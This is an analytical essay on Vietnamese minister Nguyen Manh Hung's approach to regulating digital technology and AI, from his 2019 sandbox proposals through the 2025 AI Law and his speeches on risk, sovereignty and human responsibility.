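# Nguyen Manh Hung on regulating AI: development, risk and Vietnam's AI law

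## Hung's offices and his early case for regulatory sandboxes

Nguyen Manh Hung (born 1962) is a Vietnamese politician and former telecoms executive who, as minister of science and technology, presented the country's first law devoted to artificial intelligence to the National Assembly. The Assembly passed the AI Law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam is a one-party state in which the Communist Party sets the direction of policy and the government turns it into rules. For more than seven years, Hung was the minister most directly concerned with rules for digital technology. In 2019, he was already arguing about how a state should treat technologies that its laws do not fit, such as taxi apps and mobile payments.

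Hung came to politics from Viettel, a telecoms group owned by the defence ministry, which he led until he joined the government in 2018. That year he became minister of information and communications, responsible for telecoms, the internet, information technology, the press and publishing. He held the post until the government merged ministries in early 2025. On 18 February the National Assembly approved the new structure and Hung's appointment as minister of science and technology, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025). His new ministry combined the old science ministry with the one he had been running, as Lao Động's *Portrait of new Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung* explains. Some lists date his term from 1 March, when, according to VietNamNet's *Two deputy ministers appointed to Vietnam's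 Ministry of Science and Technology*, two deputies from his former ministry took up their posts in the merged one. He left office on 8 April 2026, and his standing deputy, Vu Hai Quan, succeeded him. Lao Động's *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister* describes Quan's career.

### How Vietnam makes a law

A law often begins with a resolution of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. A ministry then writes a draft and collects comments from other ministries, businesses and experts. The cabinet, officially called "the Government", adopts the draft as its own and submits it to the National Assembly. Deputies debate the text, the drafting ministry helps to revise it, and the Assembly votes. The Government then issues decrees specifying how the law works in practice.

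Decrees matter most under a framework law, which sets out principles and leaves the details to government decrees. For example, such a law might require safety checks on "high-risk" software and let a decree list which software is high-risk. The Government can then change the list more quickly, without going back to the Assembly.

This makes it hard to tell whose opinion a minister is giving. In June 2023, while deputies were examining a telecoms bill, Hung told them that his ministry was pursuing a "soft management approach" to data centres and cloud computing, to help the sector grow while protecting national security (Van, 2023, *'Soft management approach' for data center services, cloud computing*). The phrase could have been Hung's own, his officials' or a cabinet compromise, and he would have defended it in the same words in each case.

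Hung thought ministers should do some of the drafting themselves. In remarks on the year 2023, published on the same site as his *Speech of H.E. Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2022), he argued that the head of an organisation must take a direct part in making law, because the staff given the task may never have made one. He also warned against rules that nobody can carry out, which he said either hold back development or lead people to take the law lightly. So he probably had real influence on a bill from his own ministry. Still, what he said in his own name outside the Assembly is better evidence of his views than a submission he read out on the Government's behalf. For 2019, the evidence is mostly English-language press coverage, which mixes short quotations with paraphrase.

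### Rules for the known and the unknown

Two ideas from the wider debate on technology law recur in his speeches. One is risk-based regulation, in which rules get stricter as the harm a system could do increases. A program that sorts holiday photographs might face almost no duties, while one that helps diagnose cancer would have to pass tests before a hospital could use it. To write such rules, a regulator needs at least a rough idea of what could go wrong.

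A regulatory sandbox is for cases where the regulator lacks that idea. It is a trial of a new product under relaxed rules, limited in time and scope and watched by the regulator. For instance, *Vietnam establishes legal framework for technology sandbox mechanism* (Bạch, 2026) reports that Vietnam's defence ministry has allowed drone flights in selected areas of Dien Bien province and waived certain technical standards and legal requirements for them. The results of the trial then inform the permanent rules or a decision to stop.

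Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first official sandbox, for financial technology, in June 2016, according to Nhân Dân's *Accelerating Sandbox Mechanism in Vietnam*, and more than fifty countries and territories have since adopted the method. Its use has spread beyond finance, and Kwok, in a United Nations policy brief, gives the example of Singapore's energy regulator, which used a sandbox for new ideas in electricity and gas.

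### The argument of 2019

Hung proposed a regulatory sandbox within months of becoming a minister. At the Vietnam Economic Forum on 17 January 2019, he described new digital businesses displacing old ones, citing the competition between Uber and Grab (a Singapore-based ride-hailing company) and traditional taxis, and between financial technology and banks. Hanoi Times' *Digital transformation offers Vietnam pathway to prosperity* paraphrases his argument that accepting new business models is the only way to bring new technology and talent into the country, and eventually new industries. He argued that Vietnam had to accept them faster than other countries to rise in the ranking, and that although doing so always carried a risk of losing, Vietnam did not have much to lose. He then proposed the sandbox as a closed environment in which policymakers could observe new business models in operation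 and draft suitable policy from what they saw.

So his argument was about catching up from the beginning, and the sandbox was the way to make moving fast acceptable. At a national technology forum in May, he criticized the law itself. Ha's *Vietnam opens its mind for fintech and ride sharing service* quotes him as saying, "Obsolete legal framework is not appropriate to regulate innovative things." He added that most people thought the opposite and would have to change their minds. He also advised the government to give technology firms harder tasks instead of subsidies, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam ready for new technological models*.

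Ride-hailing was the case everyone had in mind. Grab had entered Vietnam in 2014 and soon came into conflict with the taxi companies. One speaker in a later VietNamNet report traced the trouble to the Road Transport Law of 2008, which required taxis to charge by the meter and so left no obvious place for fares set by an app. Hung asked for a separate legal framework for services like Grab in a letter to Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc, as the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, or VCCI (2019), reported in May. He reasoned that a taxi company provides the whole transport service and a ride-hailing firm only part of it, so the state should manage the two differently. He proposed that the law define ride-hailing firms as companies whose platforms connect drivers with passengers.

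Other ministries disagreed. In June the transport ministry sent the prime minister a draft decree requiring app-based cars to carry a light box on the roof, as taxis do. The prime minister rejected the idea in July. "Many ministers have vetoed this proposal," he said, according to VCCI (2019), and he told the transport ministry to manage such firms with information technology instead of traditional means. The decision favoured Hung's side of the argument. But the episode also shows that many ministers had a say over a rule for taxis, and a general sandbox would affect far more than taxis.

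Hung gave his fullest statement of his position that same week, at a meeting covered by Việt Nam News' *Sandbox regulations to be sumitted for approval in Q3* (2019) on 27 July. Using Grab and the booking platform Triptour.vn as examples, he said regulators had been debating the role and responsibility of such companies for half a decade. He said a sandbox had emerged as the most suitable way to settle the existing problems while helping technology firms to develop. The trial should run within "a fixed timeframe and space", which the newspaper explains as the sectors where businesses may operate, and "It shouldn't last too long", he said.

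The newspaper also gave the underlying premise in its own words, writing that laws cannot change quickly and a sandbox lets firms and agencies try out ideas in the meantime. This fits what Hung had said in May. In the same article, Nguyen Trung Chinh, chairman of the technology group CMC, made the related point that nobody can expect the government to write policy for something that has not arrived yet.

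The two limits make the proposal more careful than "let them in and see". A fixed field keeps a failed experiment from spreading, and a fixed term stops a temporary exemption from becoming a permanent privilege. But if law changes slowly, a short trial is likely to end before the permanent rule is ready, and the regulator must either extend the trial or shut down a working business. Vietnam had already had this problem with ride-hailing. The government had approved a pilot from 2016, and in mid-2019 ministers were still arguing over what a ride-hailing company was.

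The claim that Vietnam had little to lose is even weaker. It may well be true of the country's place in the world economy, but that does not mean the people who use an untested service have little to lose. The reports of his 2019 remarks do not explain who would compensate them if a trial went wrong.

### The framework that did not come

Việt Nam News reported that the legal framework for sandboxes would go to the Government for approval in the third quarter of 2019. The newspaper did not attribute the deadline to anyone or name a ministry responsible for it, so calling it Hung's promise would be a little unfair, though it was the timetable for his idea.

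Parts of the idea did progress. In August the prime minister approved a scheme for the sharing economy that provided for sandbox trials, according to Vietstock's *Sandbox needed for developing sharing economy* (2019). On 27 September, three days before the quarter ended, the Politburo issued Resolution 52 on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the usual Vietnamese term for the current wave of digital technology. Phan, in a law journal article on sandboxes, quotes its call for the early issue of a framework for controlled trials of new technologies, products, services and business models. The Party now backed the idea, but the framework had still not been issued. In November officials, experts and businesses discussed what form a sandbox should take at a workshop reported in Vietnam Investment Review's *Sandbox* (2019). A year after the deadline Mai Fujita (2020), writing for Japan's Institute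 of Developing Economies, described Vietnam as a country where digital business developed before the rules for it.

Hung continued to support the idea. In a speech to ministers from other countries in October 2021, he called a regulatory sandbox a good option for trying out disruptive approaches, and said that developing countries can change faster because they have "less to replace, less to remove". He also made a remark that bears on the delay, saying that the success of a country's digital transformation depends on the prime minister, not the minister for information technology.

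By then Vietnam had two pilots, one for ride-hailing and one for Mobile Money, a service that lets people pay for small purchases from their mobile phone account. Hung had cited Mobile Money in 2019 as proof that the government was open to new things. The prime minister approved the two-year Mobile Money pilot in March 2021, limiting it to domestic transactions and 10 million dong (about US$430) a month. The Ministry of Information and Communications' *Mobile Money paves the way for sandbox mechanism* presents the service as the first to use the sandbox mechanism and a precedent for others.

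VCCI disagreed. In an undated report that VietNamNet carried, and that covers pilots up to 2021, the head of the chamber's legal department, Dau Anh Tuan, said that a regulatory sandbox was still absent from Vietnam. He gave several reasons for not counting the pilots:

- There were only two of them, each tied to a single kind of service, while new business models kept appearing.
- No clear procedure existed for starting one. The idea might come from a company's own proposal, and this raised worries about fairness to small firms and start-ups.
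- The pilots opened some extra room beside the existing rules, whereas a sandbox exempts firms from certain obligations.

The last point is debatable for Mobile Money, which let telecoms companies do something the law had reserved for credit institutions. Its fixed term, spending cap and state supervision make it close to what Hung described in 2019. But VCCI was right on the larger question, because Hung had offered the sandbox as a general answer to new technology, and a company with an unfamiliar product still had nowhere to apply for one.

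Vũ (2025) wrote in the same law journal that Vietnam still had no sandbox in the true sense. Nhân Dân, the Party's newspaper, blamed slow and passive policymaking. Nguyen Duc Dung, an expert on digital transformation interviewed in Việt Nam News' *Accelerating innovation*, wanted a more flexible legal framework and better coordination between agencies. VCCI, commenting on the draft of what became the Digital Technology Industry Law, warned that regulators with few staff must choose which company to admit first, and that this company may take the market before its rivals are admitted. Better coordination would not solve this problem. The chamber also objected to a condition that trials be "low risk", which it saw as a misunderstanding of what a trial is for.

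Waiting also failed to keep the public safe. In Nhân Dân, Nguyen Quang Dong, who directs the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development, pointed to peer-to-peer lending, where apps match private lenders with borrowers. The apps had multiplied without any trial scheme, fraud was rampant, and consumers were harmed. This is the best evidence for Hung's side of the 2019 debate, because it suggests that without a supervised trial, new services often reached the public unsupervised.

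A sandbox for financial technology, including peer-to-peer lending, took effect on 1 July 2025. The 2025 Law on Science, Technology and Innovation and a decree on digital technology then provided a broader legal basis. The decree took effect on 1 January 2026, more than six years after the original deadline. In early May 2026, officials were still completing the paperwork and licensing for the drone trial in Dien Bien, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam accelerates sci-tech sandbox* (2026). One of them, Tran Anh Tu, said that when a trial falls under several ministries, someone has to establish which regulations apply. Bạch reported that the defence ministry had approved the trial by 28 May, seven weeks after Hung left office.

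## AI as a chance to catch up, 2023 to mid-2025

Vietnam still had no general sandbox when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Seven months later, Hung was urging the Vietnamese state to use the same kind of technology. At a half-year review on 30 June 2023, he called virtual assistants, meaning programs that answer questions in ordinary language, one of the most effective applications of AI.

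Officials may do only what the law provides for, so they have to find their way through what Nguyen Manh Hung called a "forest" of regulations. He expected a virtual assistant to lighten that work, improve its quality and reduce officials' legal risk, according to Báo Trà Vinh's *Trợ lý ảo giúp giảm gánh nặng, giảm rủi ro pháp lý* (2023), a reprint of a VietNamNet article. An official who approves something a rule forbids can get into trouble, so a tool that finds the right rule protects the official as well as the applicant.

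The benefit depends on the tool finding the right rule. The language models behind such assistants produce text by predicting likely next words, and they can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Suppose a clerk asks whether a family needs a permit to extend its house, and the assistant answers from a decree that the government has since repealed. The clerk would then have a legal problem that the large number of regulations alone might not have caused. In the quoted remarks, Hung does not address who would be responsible for such a mistake.

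He also saw the assistants as industrial policy. Building them would go together with building a large language model for Vietnamese, which companies could then use for their own products, such as a legal assistant for the public. In late July his ministry issued a plan with two targets for 2025: at least one Vietnamese language model able to serve other applications, and a virtual assistant in every state agency. The plan listed the main obstacles as collecting enough Vietnamese text and setting up the computing power to train a model on it.

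The ministry had already chosen Viettel, the company Hung led before he joined the government, to research and test both the model and the assistant during 2023. The choice was reasonable given Viettel's capacity, but it gave one company a head start in data and experience. VCCI later worried that sandboxes would create a similar advantage.

### Narrow AI and limited resources

On 12 December 2023, Hung's ministry opened its Vietnam International Digital Week in Quang Ninh province with a roundtable on "narrow AI". Viettel AI's *Each organization, business, and individual can create their own Virtual Assistant* (2023) defines this as AI designed and trained for specific tasks. A program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays is one example. Viettel also classed its legal assistant as narrow AI. Its representative at the roundtable, Tran Manh Quan, presented the civil servants'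 assistant as one of Vietnam's first steps towards using AI in government work.

At that event Hung made his clearest statement of what AI could do for a poorer country. Developing countries that seize the opportunity "can catch up with developed countries", he said, as quoted in VOVWORLD's *Conference on narrow AI application opens Vietnam International Digital Week* (2023). He added that countries would need to cooperate more to get the most out of the AI revolution and mitigate its risks. He had made the same argument in 2019 about ride-hailing and fintech, which are less powerful technologies. At that time he proposed the sandbox as a specific way to handle the risk, whereas his 2023 call for cooperation leaves open what countries would do together.

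In its advice on AI for Vietnam's public sector, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) compared starting with narrow, sector-specific AI to pursuing basic research and large models. Narrow AI is cheap, uses data that agencies already hold, is easy to control and brings immediate results, according to *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. Basic research and large models would let the country master the core technology, but they require a lot of money and advanced computing infrastructure.

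Vietnam was short of both. The *Vietnam AI Industry Report* (2026), a Chinese country study, cites a UNESCO figure for research and development spending of 0.42% of GDP in 2021. It also cites the 2025 edition of an index of governments' readiness to use AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights, in which Vietnam ranked 45th in the world with 59.98 points. Vietnam scored 88.05 for governance and 73.21 for public-sector adoption, but only 10.66 for computing capacity. The study concludes that in the short term Vietnam's breakthroughs will come mainly from Vietnamese-language models, industry-specific products and applied engineering, with little prospect of new algorithms or foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

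The "easy to control" part also matters for regulation. If a program does one job, a regulator can list the ways it might fail and test for them. A program that reads X-rays can miss a tumour or report one that is not there, and a hospital can count how often each happens. A regulator can't write such a short list for a general model, because people can use it for almost anything.

The civil servants' assistant does not fit neatly into this scheme because its job is narrow, but Hung wanted to build it on a large Vietnamese language model, the expensive option on UNDP's list. Nguyen Ai Viet, a former director of an information technology institute at Vietnam National University, advised Vietnam to favour industry-specific systems over large language models, according to a VietNamNet article on the country's AI strategy. He distinguished a "leading" strategy, which suits powers like the United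 States and China, from an "adaptive" one, in which a smaller economy applies AI to its own problems, and he put Vietnam in the second group.

The argument for funding a Vietnamese model anyway is independence. In the same article, Tran Thanh Long of the University of Warwick warned that Vietnam could become a "digital colony" without control of core AI technologies. A Vietnamese model might also serve users better, at least if foreign companies neglect the language. These are decent reasons, but they serve a different goal from catching up quickly in income. A country with that goal can rent or download the best foreign model it can get, and the money it puts into a weaker domestic one pays for control. Hung's 2023 remarks treat catching up and independence as one project.

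The catching-up argument also depends on latecomers gaining more from AI than rich countries do, and rich countries have more computers. Hung gave one reason to expect this when he said in 2021 that developing countries have less to replace. This may be true of a ministry that has never bought a records system and can start with a modern one. But the argument is weaker for AI than for mobile payments, because an AI assistant needs good digital records, which countries with old systems often have.

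By November 2024, Hung was comparing AI with the steam engine. Opening that year's Digital Week, he called AI the core technology of the Fourth Industrial Revolution but said the world was still looking for its breakthrough application. He thought virtual assistants could be that application, provided they were personal and worked from each individual's or organisation's data and knowledge, according to *AI is core technology of 4th Industrial Revolution* (2024) from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology. Such an assistant is more useful because it knows more about its user, but it can also do more damage if the data leak. The ministry's account of his speech mentions the benefit but not the risk.

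### What he told Southeast Asian governments

Hung made much of his comment on AI rules in this period to other members of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Such audiences invite general language. In December 2023 he said that AI brings opportunities and challenges, and that choices about how to use and regulate it would be decisive in shaping the future, as reported in VOV's *Vietnam International Digital Week opens in Quang Ninh* (2023). He repeated this almost word for word at the ASEAN Future Forum in Hanoi on 23 April 2024.

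The ministry published the full address as *Speech by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung at Plenary 1- ASEAN Future Forum* (2024), which makes it better evidence than a press summary. The speech has three parts, on institutions, infrastructure and skills. The minister mentions AI once, in the part on institutions, without naming a particular danger or proposing a particular rule. Most of the speech is about topics such as 5G, submarine cables and basic digital skills for the region's nearly 700 million people.

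Just before the AI passage, Hung said that "Digital transformation is more of an institutional revolution than a revolution of technologies," and he asked for a new legal framework to make sure that digital businesses are "legal and protected by law". A business that existing law does not cover is in constant danger of a ban, as Grab had been. New law removes that danger, so regulation can help an industry grow. Hung did not discuss in the speech what the public needs from the same framework.

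He was more specific in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025, at a meeting of ASEAN digital ministers where he served as vice-chair (ASEAN, 2025). According to VietNamNet's (2025) paraphrase, he stressed safety and recommended open technologies to support it, including open-source AI and Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with parts from different suppliers. He wanted governments to combat online fraud by regulating service providers and digital platforms and improving people's digital skills. He also encouraged ministers to be bold in using sandboxes.

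The report does not explain the link between open-source AI and safety. Developers of open-source or open-weight models publish them for anyone to download and run. A ministry can then keep its data on its own servers, outside experts can examine the model, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. This improves security for a government worried about dependence. However, a swindler can also download the model and remove any safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A model that writes fluent Vietnamese makes it easier to produce convincing scam messages in Vietnamese. Hung asked for both open-source AI and less online fraud, but these goals may conflict, and the paraphrase does not show him weighing one against the other.

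### The Digital Technology Industry Law

Meanwhile, Hung's ministry was drafting the Digital Technology Industry Law, which was meant to promote companies that make digital products and included AI as one of several subjects. On 8 October 2024, Hung presented the draft to the National Assembly's Standing Committee, which runs the Assembly's business between sessions. The draft then had eight chapters and 73 articles, according to *Digital technology law to drive economic and technology breakthroughs* (Hồng, 2024). Hung said the law would help Vietnamese companies move from assembly and outsourcing to designing products and mastering core technologies.

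Hồng also quotes him as saying that with the right policies Vietnam could become "a pioneering country, leading the fourth industrial revolution", which goes well beyond catching up. VnEconomy translated the article with an AI platform, so the wording may not be exact, but the ambition is consistent with what he told the full Assembly the next month. He presented being early with a law as an achievement in itself, saying that if deputies passed it at their next session, Vietnam would be in the first group of countries with a separate law on the digital industry.

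The draft Law on Digital Technology Industry gave AI a separate chapter. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* describes its purpose as promoting AI while managing the risks.

Hung explained the reasoning on 30 November 2024, when the Assembly debated the draft. The law would set general principles for managing and developing new matters that are still evolving, and the Government would add the details, which would keep the rules flexible. He said management must both keep up with development and create it. The draft took this approach to digital assets and AI. Phạm gives this account in *Vietnam must be in the leading group in digital technology*, published in English by the newspaper Lao Động.

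It is safer to treat "managing to develop" as a fair label for the position Hung defended that day than as a quotation or as his doctrine. Phạm's article gives the passage without quotation marks, as part of a summary of his speech, and the sentence about management does not name him as the speaker. He was also defending a Government bill, so the position was not his alone.

This is the framework-law method. It deals with outdated law better than the sandbox he proposed in 2019, because the Government can keep revising its decrees after any trial ends.

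The drawback is that the Assembly no longer makes the important decisions. Deputies can approve a principle such as "AI must be safe" without knowing which systems will need a test, who will carry it out or what will happen to a company that skips it. Companies don't know either until the decree is issued, and Vietnam's record on sandboxes suggests that the details may take years.

The phrase "create development" raises another difficulty. A regulator that has to keep up with an industry can still tell it to stop, but a ministry that must also make the industry grow works against its own targets whenever it sets a strict rule. Hung's ministry had set targets for a Vietnamese language model, picked the company to work on it and drafted the rules that would apply to it. This doesn't prove that the ministry would be lenient with the company, but it creates a temptation that an independent regulator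 would not have.

### Resolution 57 and the liability exemption

Three weeks after that debate, on 22 December 2024, the Politburo issued Resolution 57, which named AI as a strategic technology and aimed to put Vietnam among Southeast Asia's top three countries for AI research and development by 2030. The Politburo told lawmakers to give up the habit of banning whatever they cannot manage. It also called for supervised trials of new technology and for exempting companies and individuals from liability when such trials cause economic damage for reasons outside their control.

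These positions are close to Hung's, but he held the main ones before the resolution, so he was not carrying out the Party's instructions on them. He had proposed the sandbox almost six years earlier, and the draft law and his statement on management also came before the resolution. The resolution turned a minister's preference into the Party's line. In March 2025, *Tiếp tục tháo gỡ, tạo động lực phát triển khoa học* (Bavutex, 2025), on a provincial government site, presented the digital industry law and a new science law as following the spirit of Resolution 57. From then on, Hung's statements in favour of trials and tolerance for risk are weaker evidence of his personal beliefs, because any minister in his post would have said much the same.

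The National Assembly passed the Digital Technology Industry Law on 14 June 2025. Its AI provisions set out principles, including that AI should serve people and remain under human control. They also subject high-risk systems to closer management, require labels on certain AI-generated products and leave much of the detail to the Government. Hung had described this division of labour in November.

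The law also contains a sandbox for new digital products and services, with an exemption from liability during trials. Some exemption is necessary because companies have little reason to join a trial if they can be held liable for doing things the ordinary rules forbid, and officials have little reason to approve one if they fear punishment when it fails.

The scope of the exemption matters a great deal, though. Excusing a company from a fine for breaking a rule that the trial has suspended costs the public nothing, but excusing it from compensating a customer injured by its product leaves the loss with the customer, who may not have known about the trial. Exempting participants makes the question of compensation, open since 2019, more pressing. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would be one way to answer it.

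### Accepting risk in research

In early 2025, Hung made a related argument about public funding for science, which readers can easily mistake for a statement about AI. He said that the state should judge research by its results instead of its procedures, and accept risk while managing it. If a funding agency checks every invoice and treats a failed experiment as waste, researchers will propose only what they already know will work. So the agency should agree on a goal, leave the method to the researchers and expect some projects to fail.

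This is sound for research. A funder can spread its money over a hundred projects, lose most of it on ninety and still gain overall if a few of the rest succeed. The country gets the benefits, while the funder bears the losses, which are mostly money it had chosen to risk.

The reasoning doesn't carry over to AI products without changes. When a hospital's diagnostic system misses a cancer, the patient bears the loss, and the developer's profits elsewhere do not make up for it. Judging by results also means waiting for them, and when a system can hurt people, regulators use procedures such as testing to find problems before anyone is injured. Hung did not claim that the same rule should govern both. But "accept risk, and manage it" became a common theme of Vietnamese technology policy that year, and any use of it has to take into account who bears the risk.

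### The risks he named

The risks Hung specified between 2023 and mid-2025 were mostly practical. He worried that officials could break rules they had failed to find, and that criminals could defraud people online. The plans for a Vietnamese model and open technologies also reflected a concern about depending on others. Otherwise, he referred to AI's "challenges" and "risks" without saying what they were.

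In the reports of these remarks, Hung does not discuss biased decisions, invasion of privacy, job losses or AI systems that escape human control, or explain who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. He may have covered some of this elsewhere, and short news items about conferences tend to focus on optimistic remarks. Still, he had a good opportunity to raise these issues in early 2025, when he had moved to the science ministry and deputies discussed the draft law again. Pham Trong Nghia, a deputy, supported the draft's emphasis on ethics, transparency and accountability. He also asked for it to include principles protecting human rights and to make those who produce, own or manage AI systems legally accountable.

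According to VietNamNet's report of the debate, Hung replied by speaking about the importance of the digital industry to Vietnam's economy, the difference between information technology and digital technology, and a new approach to technical standards. The report includes no answer on human rights or accountability for AI.

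## Fast, safe and humane: his arguments of August to December 2025

In the second half of 2025, Hung began to describe AI's dangers as much greater, and by September he was comparing them with the atomic bomb. He set out his position four times between August and December, as the AI Law moved toward the National Assembly. Full English texts exist for three of these statements, so his views are better documented than in earlier years.

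At a forum on 29 August 2025, Hung announced that Vietnam would pass an AI law by the end of the year and was preparing a new national strategy and a code of ethics, The Hanoi Times reported in *Vietnam to pass first artificial intelligence law and unveil national strategy*. "AI must be developed quickly, but also safely and humanely," he said. On 15 September he gave a long speech at a national conference in Hanoi, which the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology published as *AI supports, but does not replace human thinking, values, and responsibilities* (Nguyen, 2025). On 27 October he opened a ministerial roundtable on AI governance with a short address, *Opening remarks by Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (Nguyen, 2025).

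The last of the four is an article under his own name, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (Nguyen, 2025). The journal published it on 5 December, five days before the Assembly passed the law. Most of it repeats the September speech almost sentence for sentence, with some additions.

### AI as infrastructure

Hung argued that AI was becoming national infrastructure, like electricity, telecommunications or the internet. He said whoever masters AI will have an advantage in production, health care, education, government and defence. If AI is infrastructure, the state should plan it, extend it to poor districts and keep it out of hostile hands, as people expect it to do with the power grid. He promised a national AI supercomputing centre, open AI data and a campaign to teach the whole population to use AI.

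The comparison with electricity also supports regulation, although he did not use it that way. Countries that electrified also adopted wiring standards and inspections. AI is harder to inspect, because an AI assistant's answers have no agreed standard like the correct voltage for a socket. The choice of supplier also matters more with AI, because two models can give a voter or a patient quite different advice, while a lamp works the same whichever power station feeds it.

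Hung said in September that every Vietnamese person would have a digital assistant, and that "societal intelligence will at least double" without any growth in population. In the December article he wrote that only officials of ministerial rank and above used to have assistants, who cost thousands of dollars, but that an ordinary citizen could now have one for $10. A low price is believable, because his deputy Pham Duc Long had told the August forum that the cost of using AI had fallen by 99% in two years. Hung did not explain whether the $10 would be paid once or every month, or whether the state would pay it. For 100 million people, the total would be $1 billion if paid once, or $12 billion a year if paid monthly.

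The claim about doubling seems to count each assistant as an extra mind. But millions of assistants may run on the same few models, and if one model gets a tax rule wrong, everyone who asks it gets the same wrong answer. The government's later targets are much more modest, with labour productivity expected to rise by 10–15% in sectors that apply AI, according to VietNam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). Hung had promised the updated strategy by the end of 2025, but the newspaper reported its announcement in late August 2026.

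He justified public spending by arguing that without applications there is no market, and without a market Vietnamese AI companies will stay small. He said the government would spend more on AI, and that his ministry's technology innovation fund would spend at least 30–40% of its money on supporting AI applications. VietNamNet's report of the conference put the share at 40% or more, but both of his own texts give the range. The support would include vouchers for small and medium-sized businesses to use Vietnamese AI.

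A small furniture maker could use a voucher to try a Vietnamese AI accounting assistant that it would not risk buying with its own money. The supplier would gain a customer and learn what customers need. Vouchers can help a young industry start, but they can also keep a poor product on the market if customers choose it only because the voucher does not cover a better foreign one. Ending the vouchers would show which had happened, because customers would then have to spend their own money, but Hung did not propose an end date in these texts.

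### Six principles and an ethics code

Hung said that the law and the strategy would follow six "core viewpoints", which are the same in September and December:

- risk-based management
- transparency and accountability
- people at the centre
- domestic AI development and self-reliance
- AI as a driver of fast and sustainable growth
- protection of digital sovereignty, with data, infrastructure and AI technology as its pillars.

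The first half of the list is mainly about protecting people, and the rest is about building an industry and keeping control of it. The AI Law covers both: it requires risk-based management and human supervision (VietNam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*, 2026) and supports infrastructure and technological sovereignty (VietNam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)*, 2026).

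He defended self-reliance by arguing that although big technology companies own the core technology, a smaller country's firms have an advantage because they know the local language and culture and hold specialised data. "Technology is global, but data is local," he said, so important specialised applications must run on Vietnamese infrastructure. This is a reasonable business strategy but an incomplete route to sovereignty, because a data centre in Hanoi still needs advanced chips from abroad. Nguyen Xuan Thang, a Politburo member who heads the Party's main academy, acknowledged in his address to the September conference that Vietnam's semiconductor industry was undeveloped (*Toàn văn bài phát biểu của đồng chí Nguyễn Xuân Thắng*; Nguyễn, 2025).

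The principles can also conflict. Suppose a hospital has to choose between a Vietnamese and a foreign program for reading scans, and the foreign one misses fewer tumours. Putting people at the centre favours the foreign program, while self-reliance favours the Vietnamese one. Hung did not rank the principles, so they do not settle the choice.

Hung said the national ethics code would be in harmony with international standards but fit Vietnamese realities. He did not describe what it would contain or say whether anyone would enforce it. The code's value depends on which of these two aims takes priority when they conflict. For example, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance, and a one-party state might want to adapt that standard.

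Hung was firmest on human responsibility. In both long texts, he said that AI is a powerful tool but humans make the final decisions, and that AI should support "human thinking, values, and responsibilities" without replacing them. This principle rules out blaming the machine, but it does not identify the responsible person, who could be the developer, the hospital manager who bought the system or the doctor who followed its advice.

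Another part of his programme makes this harder to achieve. Hung preferred the term "AI transformation" to "AI application", by which he meant restructuring organisations, industries and the running of the country around AI. For example, a permit office that once had twenty officials to study applications might have AI draft every decision and two officials sign several hundred a day. The officials would still formally make the final decision, but they would no longer have time to question the drafts. For their judgement to matter, the office would have to give up some of the savings that justified the change.

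### "And" and the narrow corridor

Hung's answer to conflicts between goals was to combine them, using the word "and". In the September speech he said this word could sum up Vietnam's whole path in AI, and he listed many pairs to combine, including cooperation and self-reliance, Big Tech and start-ups, creativity and control, and open data and protected data. He said that people had mostly used "or" throughout history, and that a civilisation's level depends on how well people know when to use "and" instead. In December he added that "or" had caused many wars.

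For some of his pairs this is good advice. A country can use both large and small AI models, and officials would waste their time arguing over which to allow. But a given patient's record is either open or protected. A health ministry can publish totals and keep the records private. This is a sensible compromise, but someone still has to decide how much detail is safe to publish. The goals in "fast, safe and humane" can conflict in the same way. If a safety test takes six months, a company has to either sell the product before the test ends or wait.

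A speech is a poor place for detailed rules, and Hung may have wanted to stop officials from presenting safety and innovation as a choice when both are possible, as they sometimes do. But when the two goals do conflict, a regulator needs to know which comes first, and Hung's wording does not rank them.

In October he told the visiting ministers that AI must walk "a narrow corridor - between chaos and control, between freedom and fear", and that their task was "not to slow innovation, but to guide it with wisdom and responsibility". He then gave much the same list of pairs as in September. The corridor is a better image than the pairs because it allows that a government can regulate too much or too little, whereas joining the pairs with "and" suggests that more of everything is possible. But he did not describe what either mistake would look like. He also used "control" in two ways, as a danger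 opposite chaos and as something to balance with creativity.

The phrase was probably familiar to some in his audience from *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty survives only where a strong state and a strong society hold each other in check. Hung did not mention them, but he too spoke of a strong state and an open society. In his version, the state safeguards human values while society supplies creativity and dialogue. He left out their argument that society must also restrain the state. That omission matters for AI because governments are among its most powerful users.

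### Greater than the atomic bomb

Hung gave his strongest warning about AI near the end of the September speech and repeated it in December. He said AI may be more powerful than nuclear energy, so its problems may be greater than the atomic bomb. He described AI and the problems it creates as twins, "like yin and yang", that grow up together. Because people cannot eliminate these problems, he argued, they must live with them and manage them wisely. He did not conclude that governments should restrict AI as they restrict nuclear weapons.

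This is persuasive as a description of everyday harms. Societies never eliminated road accidents, but they reduced them with seat belts, driving tests and better roads, often after studying crashes. AI fraud will probably follow a similar course.

But he applied the same reasoning to harms on the scale of the nuclear bomb. Learning from accidents works only if people survive them and can repair the damage, and no government would plan to improve its handling of nuclear war through experience. Countries dealt with the bomb largely by limiting access to it, through inspections and a treaty against its spread. They could do so partly because uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can count. An AI model file is much easier to copy and hide. If he meant the comparison literally, it supports stricter control of the most powerful systems than he proposed, though such control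 would probably be harder to achieve than it was for nuclear weapons.

He may not have meant the comparison literally. He said "may", and he could have been trying to make officials take the subject seriously. If so, the comparison adds little to his argument about what the law should contain.

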